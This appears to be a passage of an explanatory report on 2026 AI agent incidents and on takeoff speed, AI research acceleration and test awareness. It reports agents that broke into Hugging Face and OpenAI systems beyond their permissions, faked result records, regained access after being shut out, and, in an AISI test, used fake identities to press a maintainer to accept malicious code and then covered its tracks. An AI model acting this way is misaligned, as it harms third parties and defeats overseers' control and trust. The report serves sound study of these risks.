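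The attack also grew sharply after one discovery. Early on 11 July, an agent found a way to extract data from a Hugging Face server. The share of agents on the board involved in the attack rose from about 20% before then to more than 90% by that afternoon. The models had not changed in those hours, but the discovery had made the attack look worthwhile to hundreds of agents.

### How people regained control

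OpenAI had several chances to intervene earlier. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff traced an alert to an ExploitGym run but decided not to stop the run. On 4 July, the volume of agent activity crashed the shared service. OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' access, blocked the flaw they had used and started a fresh copy of the service. The staff in charge of the response didn't realise how much the agents had been communicating. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had a new board and a new route to the internet.

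Most of the agents in the attack stopped early on 12 July, when many runs ended at the same moment. METR suspects that an outside process killed them but doesn't know what it was. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. According to METR, when their stolen passwords stopped working, one agent decided to wait and another reported to the board that the password no longer worked. But agents also returned to attacking OpenAI's own systems, and by 19 July they had administrator access to one of its research clusters. An alert that day led OpenAI to investigate. On 20 July it connected the activity to the Hugging Face attack and began shutting the activity down. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model.

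On 19 July, a different internal model, with different post-training and working in a separate test, found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the shared service and used them to gain administrator access again. Ending the original runs would not have prevented this, because a file had preserved the earlier agents' progress even though no single agent had lasted throughout.

Agents also tried to falsify the records of what they did. METR found faked results in about 7% of the records it examined, all apparently small trials of the technique. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless they concern different logs. The agents' reasoning was almost always about fooling the scorer rather than human investigators, but the same technique could also help to fool investigators.

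OpenAI thinks existing safeguards would have made a large difference. It had not applied its system for monitoring models' written reasoning to these tests, but estimates that the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and scaffold it uses for customers reduced the models' tendency to break into infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI produced both figures itself, after it knew what to look for.

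### An agent with fake identities

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem later the same month. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which agents had to attack a simulated computer network. In this case, the testers had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

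Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two in a single run. About 21% of the 43 Mythos 5 runs went out of bounds, compared with 3% of the 35 Sol runs. The actions were not independent, because most came from one long effort by a single agent.

That agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's volunteer maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged it, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused the code. One agent also posted public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

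The agents were again trying to complete an assigned task. Nobody told them to deceive anyone, but according to Pinsent Masons (2026), AISI acknowledges in its technical report that nobody had explicitly told them what they were forbidden to do online. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that the challenge couldn't be solved within the rules. That mistake can't fully explain the behavior, because agents also overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed.

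AISI can't say when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. An agent that mistook a maintainer for part of the simulation made a factual error, which clearer labelling might prevent, but one that knew the maintainer was real was willing to deceive a person to pass a test.

The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of an alert on 28 July, which came from general network monitoring because nobody was watching the test itself as it ran. The models had open access, so they could act as they did without escaping. AISI had judged the same access acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as the models improved. The danger in this case grew because more capable models were given the same permissions.

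### A mistaken target and an order never to stop

Anthropic has disclosed that models under test breached three real organisations. In the Opus 4.7 case, the testers had asked the model to carry out an attack, and an accidental internet connection let it attack the wrong company. This is weak evidence that the model had an unintended goal, unless it recognised that the company was real and continued anyway.

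In a case reported in October 2026, a group called Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task and ordered them never to stop. The agents then probed the website of Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI. Epoch could not confirm which model was responsible. Because people supplied both the goal and the order to keep going, the case provides little evidence of what agents would do unprompted. But it shows how someone can cause trouble for a third party without intending an attack, by giving an agent a task it cannot finish and telling it to keep going.

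### Early loss of control or over-persistent problem-solving

Russell considers what happened at Hugging Face a loss of control, while OpenAI calls it a "warning shot" and evidence that loss-of-control incidents are now possible. A more reassuring reading is that testers gave persistent agents impossible tasks, removed the usual safeguards and left a way out, and the agents then did too much of what training had rewarded. On that reading, clearer instructions and better security would largely solve the problem.

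The incidents are unlikely to have been a publicity stunt to advertise how powerful the models were, though Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators suspected one. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents. AISI is a government body with no model to sell. METR took no payment for its investigation beyond free use of OpenAI's models, though OpenAI could remove confidential details from the published version.

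METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* (2026). The behaviour therefore isn't confined to one company. We can't calculate a rate from these incidents without knowing how many runs went well.

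The two readings disagree more about what to expect next than about what happened. When Soares says an AI wants an outcome in the behaviourist sense, he means roughly this kind of over-persistent problem-solving, and an agent that treats a security barrier as one more obstacle is dangerous whether or not it has any aim beyond the task. But the classic argument also requires agents that work against people's attempts to correct them. Most of the Hugging Face agents' deception targeted automated checks, and METR found only rare and weak signs of reasoning about how to avoid human detection. The AISI agent that covered its tracks in front of a maintainer is stronger evidence that agents will work against people, though it is unclear whether it thought he was real.

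Agents that understood the limits of their task and crossed them anyway are the hardest cases to explain as fixable faults in how developers train persistence. At Hugging Face, agents did this despite clear instructions about which flaw to use. In the shutdown experiments, a clear instruction had been enough to make Gemini comply every time. The difference may be that Gemini missed only a few maths problems by complying, whereas an ExploitGym agent that respected its limits had no way to pass. OpenAI now plans to reward models for recognising a broken task and stopping. If that works on tasks unlike those used in training, it would support the view that the faults are fixable.

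Events in the first week of July best support Russell's reading. After finding that agents had compromised its systems, OpenAI removed their access and repaired the flaw, but within days the agents got back in by another route. The attempt to correct them failed partly because people didn't understand what they were correcting. Once they understood, they could still turn the agents off, since the agents were running on OpenAI's computers.

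## Does gradual progress give warning in time?

Gradual progress protects people only if weak systems fail visibly before stronger ones can do irreparable harm, and somebody understands those failures soon enough to act. OpenAI saw several signs of trouble in the weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face, but responded to some of them without understanding what was going on.

### The debate over takeoff speed

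Yudkowsky debated the speed of takeoff with the economist Robin Hanson in 2008 and with Christiano in late 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises the later debate, in which Christiano predicted that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Output now grows just under 3% a year and doubles about every 25 years. Doubling in four years would require growth of about 19% a year. If Christiano is right, people will live through an unprecedented boom before AI becomes powerful enough to double output in one year.

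His main reason was that inventions usually have slightly worse predecessors, which are useful too. A company that can almost build a world-changing AI can probably build a very profitable one. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

Yudkowsky thought the predecessors of a dangerous AI might have little effect on the economy. Regulators can keep self-driving cars off the roads for years, but an AI could do harm without their approval. A system that expected people to shut it down if they knew its abilities could also hide them. Economic output would then grow normally until it was too late. He also doubted that AI itself would improve smoothly. The Wright brothers, for example, didn't build the first aeroplane that could fly by enlarging one that almost could.

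The world economy still grows far too slowly to test Christiano's prediction. But according to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Quickly, There's No Time*, Christiano said in November 2026 that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause. This is consistent with his earlier view, because growth can accelerate smoothly and still leave people very little time.

### How often technology leaps

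*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, looks at how often other technologies have leapt ahead of their trends. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.) The group measures a leap by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. By this measure, chess programs made a leap of just over five years in 2007. The group had verified only about five leaps of more than ten years in any technology, but its search was unfinished.

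AI Impacts also examined reasons AI might be an exception. One is that developers can copy a finished system onto many computers at once. The group replied that the copies would mostly replace software that was only slightly worse, as happens when a new audio player comes out. It found none of the arguments convincing but considered the question open.

The count leaves out measures that start from zero, such as the number of scooters when someone builds the first one. AI Impacts thinks these cases rarely matter, because an important new ability would also improve some older and broader measure, such as how well people can turn resources into profit. This is less reassuring for loss of control, because the relevant ability is acting successfully against human opposition, and nobody has decades of data on how well machines do that.

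### Measuring the trend in AI

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how long a task AI can complete. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, then estimated the length of task, in human time, that each model completes half the time. METR assumes that success falls smoothly as tasks get longer, along a curve that we can write as

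chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls. If h is four hours and b is 1, the model completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

The time horizons of AI models have recently doubled about every four months. In May 2026, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours. Above that limit, researchers can't reliably use these tasks to tell steady growth from a sudden jump.

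METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that the capabilities relevant to AI research and development (R&D) are becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities continued to grow exponentially, but that models were weaker at work that required judgment. When models designed new tests for AI, for example, METR's staff found none of them useful.

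The trend is more reliable than the individual measurements. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The analysis also couldn't rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which might bias the trend.

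A large increase in time horizon may also come from a modest improvement in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) drops METR's assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Difficulty rose much more steadily outside that range. A model's time horizon could therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 with a modest improvement, but need a far larger one to rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

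Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many tests into one score, shows a clearer change. The best scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI found a speed-up on three measures that draw mostly on programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers, but it cautions that other abilities may not have sped up as much.

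Results on ARC-AGI-3, a test built from unfamiliar puzzle games, look much more like a jump. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best score was about 0.5% in March 2026, 30% in July and 62.7% in early September. Yet the ratio of points won to points missed roughly tripled each month in both periods, so the same rise looks sudden on one scale and steady on the other, though three results are too few to establish a trend. Scores also depend on the scaffold. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard scaffold and, on the same day, 99.9% in one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context.

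### Emergent abilities

Researchers have argued about such sudden rises since 2022, when Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which larger language models have and smaller ones lack. On some arithmetic tasks, for instance, models scored close to zero below a certain size and much better above it.

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that all-or-nothing scoring often creates the jump. Suppose a model has to give a five-digit answer, and its chance of getting each digit right is independent of the others. It gets the whole answer right about 8% of the time at 60% accuracy per digit, 33% at 80%, and 77% at 95%. If only perfect answers count, the ability can seem to appear suddenly even though accuracy per digit improved gradually.

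This shows that scores can rise sharply without a sharp change in the model. But all-or-nothing scoring is sometimes the right choice. A password with one wrong character doesn't work, so someone defending a computer system should care how often an attacker gets the whole password right.

A smooth measure also gives little warning if nobody knows which abilities go with which score. OpenAI has proposed comparing models by perplexity, a measure of how uncertain they are about the next token in real text. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI's figures differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Most of the progress between them came from post-training, which perplexity doesn't capture. Yudkowsky commented that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity.

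### Threshold effects

A small change can determine whether a nuclear chain reaction dies out or grows. Splitting an atom releases neutrons, which can split more atoms. The multiplication factor is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the previous generation. At a factor of 0.99, the number of neutrons falls to 0.37 of its starting value after 100 generations and almost to zero after 1,000. At 1.01, it grows to 2.7 times its starting value after 100 generations and about 21,000 times after 1,000.

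Yudkowsky and Soares note in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* that adding a little uranium moves the neutron multiplication factor smoothly past 1 without changing the physics of each collision.

Reactors also show that people can cross a threshold safely. Operators raise the factor slightly above 1 whenever they start a reactor. In a typical power reactor, most neutrons cause the next fission within a fraction of a millisecond, which would leave no time to react, but about 0.65% of the neutrons from uranium fission appear seconds later. If the factor exceeds 1 by less than that share, the reaction needs the late neutrons to keep growing, so it grows slowly enough to control. If the factor is higher, the reaction can grow too fast for anyone to stop.

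The reactor comparison suggests that the speed of growth beyond a threshold matters as much as the threshold. Reactor engineers know where the dangerous point is, but Yudkowsky and Soares stress that nobody knows where the thresholds in AI lie, or whether one missing ability, such as long-term memory, is all that holds current systems back.

### Could AI research become self-sustaining?

The feedback loop in AI research is the most likely place for such a threshold. Suppose one unit of improvement in AI helps researchers make r more units, which lead to r² more, and so on. If r is below 1, the total is 1/(1 − r), which is 2 units when r is 0.5 and 10 when r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the improvements continue until something else limits them. AI Impacts points out that feedback loops are common and rarely become powerful enough to dominate, so finding one in AI research doesn't show that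 r is close to 1.

The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company, saw results for unreleased models, and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the speed-up on the main measure at 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

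If that guess is right, AI now adds roughly 0.8 times the old pace of progress. Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal by saying the details would show others how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

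Other explanations are possible. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4. A comment on the report in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist began in 2024, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, by a factor of about two. OpenAI's speedup came in 2024, when its agents were too weak to have caused it, and is usually attributed to reinforcement learning for reasoning. Anthropic's may have come from the same method a year later. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz replies to a related argument. He accepts that Anthropic's public models could fit a single step up at Mythos, but says that its newer internal models don't.

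Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This makes the 80% figure less certain, though it doesn't necessarily contradict METR's finding about training compute, since a company can also spend more on staff and experiments.

Anthropic's employees reported much larger gains. In informal polls, users of its best internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR considered this very weak evidence. Even an accurate estimate would not mean that research went 12 times as fast, because the work that AI doesn't speed up becomes the bottleneck, as Kwa argues about coding. If half of the work went 12 times as fast and the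 rest didn't change, the whole would go only about 1.85 times as fast.

If progress in AI research depends on experiments and human judgment, they may therefore limit how fast it accelerates, as the late neutrons do in a reactor. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's research still advances mainly with AI assistance, and that METR saw no major bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But METR had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times and wasn't confident in this conclusion.

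Anthropic's automation index suggests that people are doing less of the company's AI research and development. The company said in September that Claude led 26% of this work in August, up from under 1% in February, according to ratings made by Anthropic's own models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* found slower change. Between March and October, agents' estimated success on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% to 46%. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

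Naam puts more weight on the difference between tests and real work. He calculates that AI systems succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Forecasts from test scores suggest that these task lengths, or horizons, should be 41 and 33 times as long. A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, which would take 20 months at one doubling every four months. His stronger evidence is that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than such forecasts predicted, although four months is a short time to judge a trend.

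None of this is a leap by AI Impacts' measure. A year at 1.9 times the earlier pace puts Anthropic 0.9 years ahead of its old trend, far short of the ten years that measure requires. Whether the pace keeps rising matters more. If it stayed at twice the old rate, the next two years would bring four years of progress at that old rate. If it instead grew steadily from there, doubling each year, they would bring almost nine. The data are not yet enough to tell which is happening. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

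Even people who follow the trends closely did not expect this. Kokotajlo had put the chance of such acceleration at about 4%, and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. After METR's report, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, moved his median date for an AI that can take over AI research from about 2030 to 2027. Mowshowitz thinks 2027 is possible but less likely than not.

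### Chimpanzees and humans

Evolution is the main precedent for a threshold in intelligence itself. Yudkowsky and Soares note that human brains are three or four times the size of chimpanzee brains but have much the same parts, and that our ancestors' brains grew gradually. Yet only humans have gone to the moon. They argue that if brains could cross a threshold through small additions, AI probably can too.

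Christiano answers that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so small changes could produce large gains in those abilities. Astral Codex Ten compares this to a company that makes excellent products but has no sales department. Sales would soar overnight if it opened one, but most companies would have done so at the start. AI developers want useful systems and make every easy improvement they can find, so fewer such gains should remain. AI Impacts adds that humans may owe much of their success to language and shared knowledge, which language models already learn from.

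Yudkowsky replies that evolution selected humans for tasks like making stone tools, and the resulting abilities turned out to be general enough to build nuclear plants. AI might acquire a similarly general ability before it has transformed the economy.

Christiano's answer seems stronger for the abilities that developers try to improve than for dangerous side effects. OpenAI rewarded agents for persistence and cooperation, and the agents used both to attack Hugging Face. An ability to evade human control could likewise grow quickly because nobody was trying to improve or measure it. Still, evolution provides only one example of such a threshold. GPT-3 had over 100 times as many adjustable values as GPT-2, a far larger increase than from a chimpanzee brain to a human one, but it didn't cross a comparable threshold.

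### A warning line that was hard to see

To prepare for faster AI research, Anthropic had set itself a warning threshold. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that before AI enables the company to make two years of progress in one, it plans to monitor everything that happens inside its AI development and make its models harder to steal. According to Cotra, the policy compares current progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and counts an increase only if AI is a plausible cause.

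In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report. METR thought a survey of how staff used the models provided little evidence, and that the report's argument left out how much AI might speed up research before fully automating it.

In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less definite in the private version, where it called it plausible that the speedup had already exceeded that factor. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that the speedup had already reached a factor of 2. By November Anthropic was telling investors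 that it might "imminently" reach that factor, while Cotra thought it already had.

Gradual progress made this warning easier to miss. A sudden fivefold acceleration would have made it clear that Anthropic had reached its limit, but a slow rise towards twofold left room for months of disagreement. Anthropic could reduce this problem by acting at the low end of the plausible range instead of waiting for its best estimate to reach twofold.

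### What changed after July

The Hugging Face attack was much harder to overlook. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned training run. It also assigned more people to safety and alignment. The time its researchers recorded on this work rose by 77% between January and September, and grew faster after the attack.

Similar failures continued. On 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India, an OpenAI agent got around a filter meant to block internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and paused other training and tool use for its most capable models. Later that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. These responses delayed the company's work and probably cost it money, so it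 did take the warnings seriously. But it continued development, as its published perplexity figures extend to GPT-6.2 and a further internal model.

US banks also made changes, although no such incident had affected them. Business Standard's *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026), a Reuters report based largely on unnamed sources, describes banks that limit how long their agents can work and prevent them from accessing passwords and activity records. Some are reviewing "kill switches" that would disconnect an agent and identify any processes it had started. They are also testing how to continue loan processing and fraud detection without agents, since a bank that can't do this work without them would struggle to use a kill switch. Banks already had some of these controls before July and only tested or strengthened them.

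Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the whole industry to slow down. Several rival companies supported him, but President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, disagreed. Governments required less than he asked for. In September six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is not legally binding. The United States and China agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents.

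The response was strongest where an organisation could protect itself by acting alone. A bank that restricts its agents keeps most of the benefit of doing so, whereas an AI company that slows down may only fall behind its rivals. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) also argues that AI companies quickly locked down their systems after the summer, but that the ability to detect loss of control has not improved as fast as AI's capabilities.

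### When models recognise tests

Tests are less useful as warnings if models can detect that they are being tested. In an invented example, testers think there is a 10% chance that a model has harmful aims. A model with such aims misbehaves in one in ten of the tests it doesn't recognise as tests and behaves well in all the others. A model without harmful aims always behaves well. The testers run 50 independent tests and see no misbehaviour.

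| Share of tests the model recognises | Chance of harmful aims after 50 clean tests |
|---|---|
| None | 0.06% |
| Half | 0.8% |
| 90% | 6% |
| All | 10% |

Fifty good results are very reassuring when the model recognises none of the tests, but they provide no evidence of safety when it recognises all of them. A gradual improvement in recognising tests can therefore remove most of the warning while the results look just as good. If the model recognised 90% of the tests, testers who assumed it recognised none would overestimate the strength of this evidence by a factor of about 100.

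A model that recognises a test doesn't always behave well. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July knew they were taking a test, which gave them a reason to misbehave because their training had rewarded passing. A model would hide its aims only if it expected misbehaviour to have a consequence it wanted to avoid, such as not being released or having its present goals changed. The agents' open misconduct is therefore little reason to trust a later model that behaves well.

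Testers can make tests more realistic, and companies can monitor ordinary use, where a model has less reason to suspect a test. Monitoring may also reveal failures that no tester thought to look for. But it detects them only once an agent has real access, so the warning comes in time only if people have already limited how much the agent can do before anyone notices a failure.
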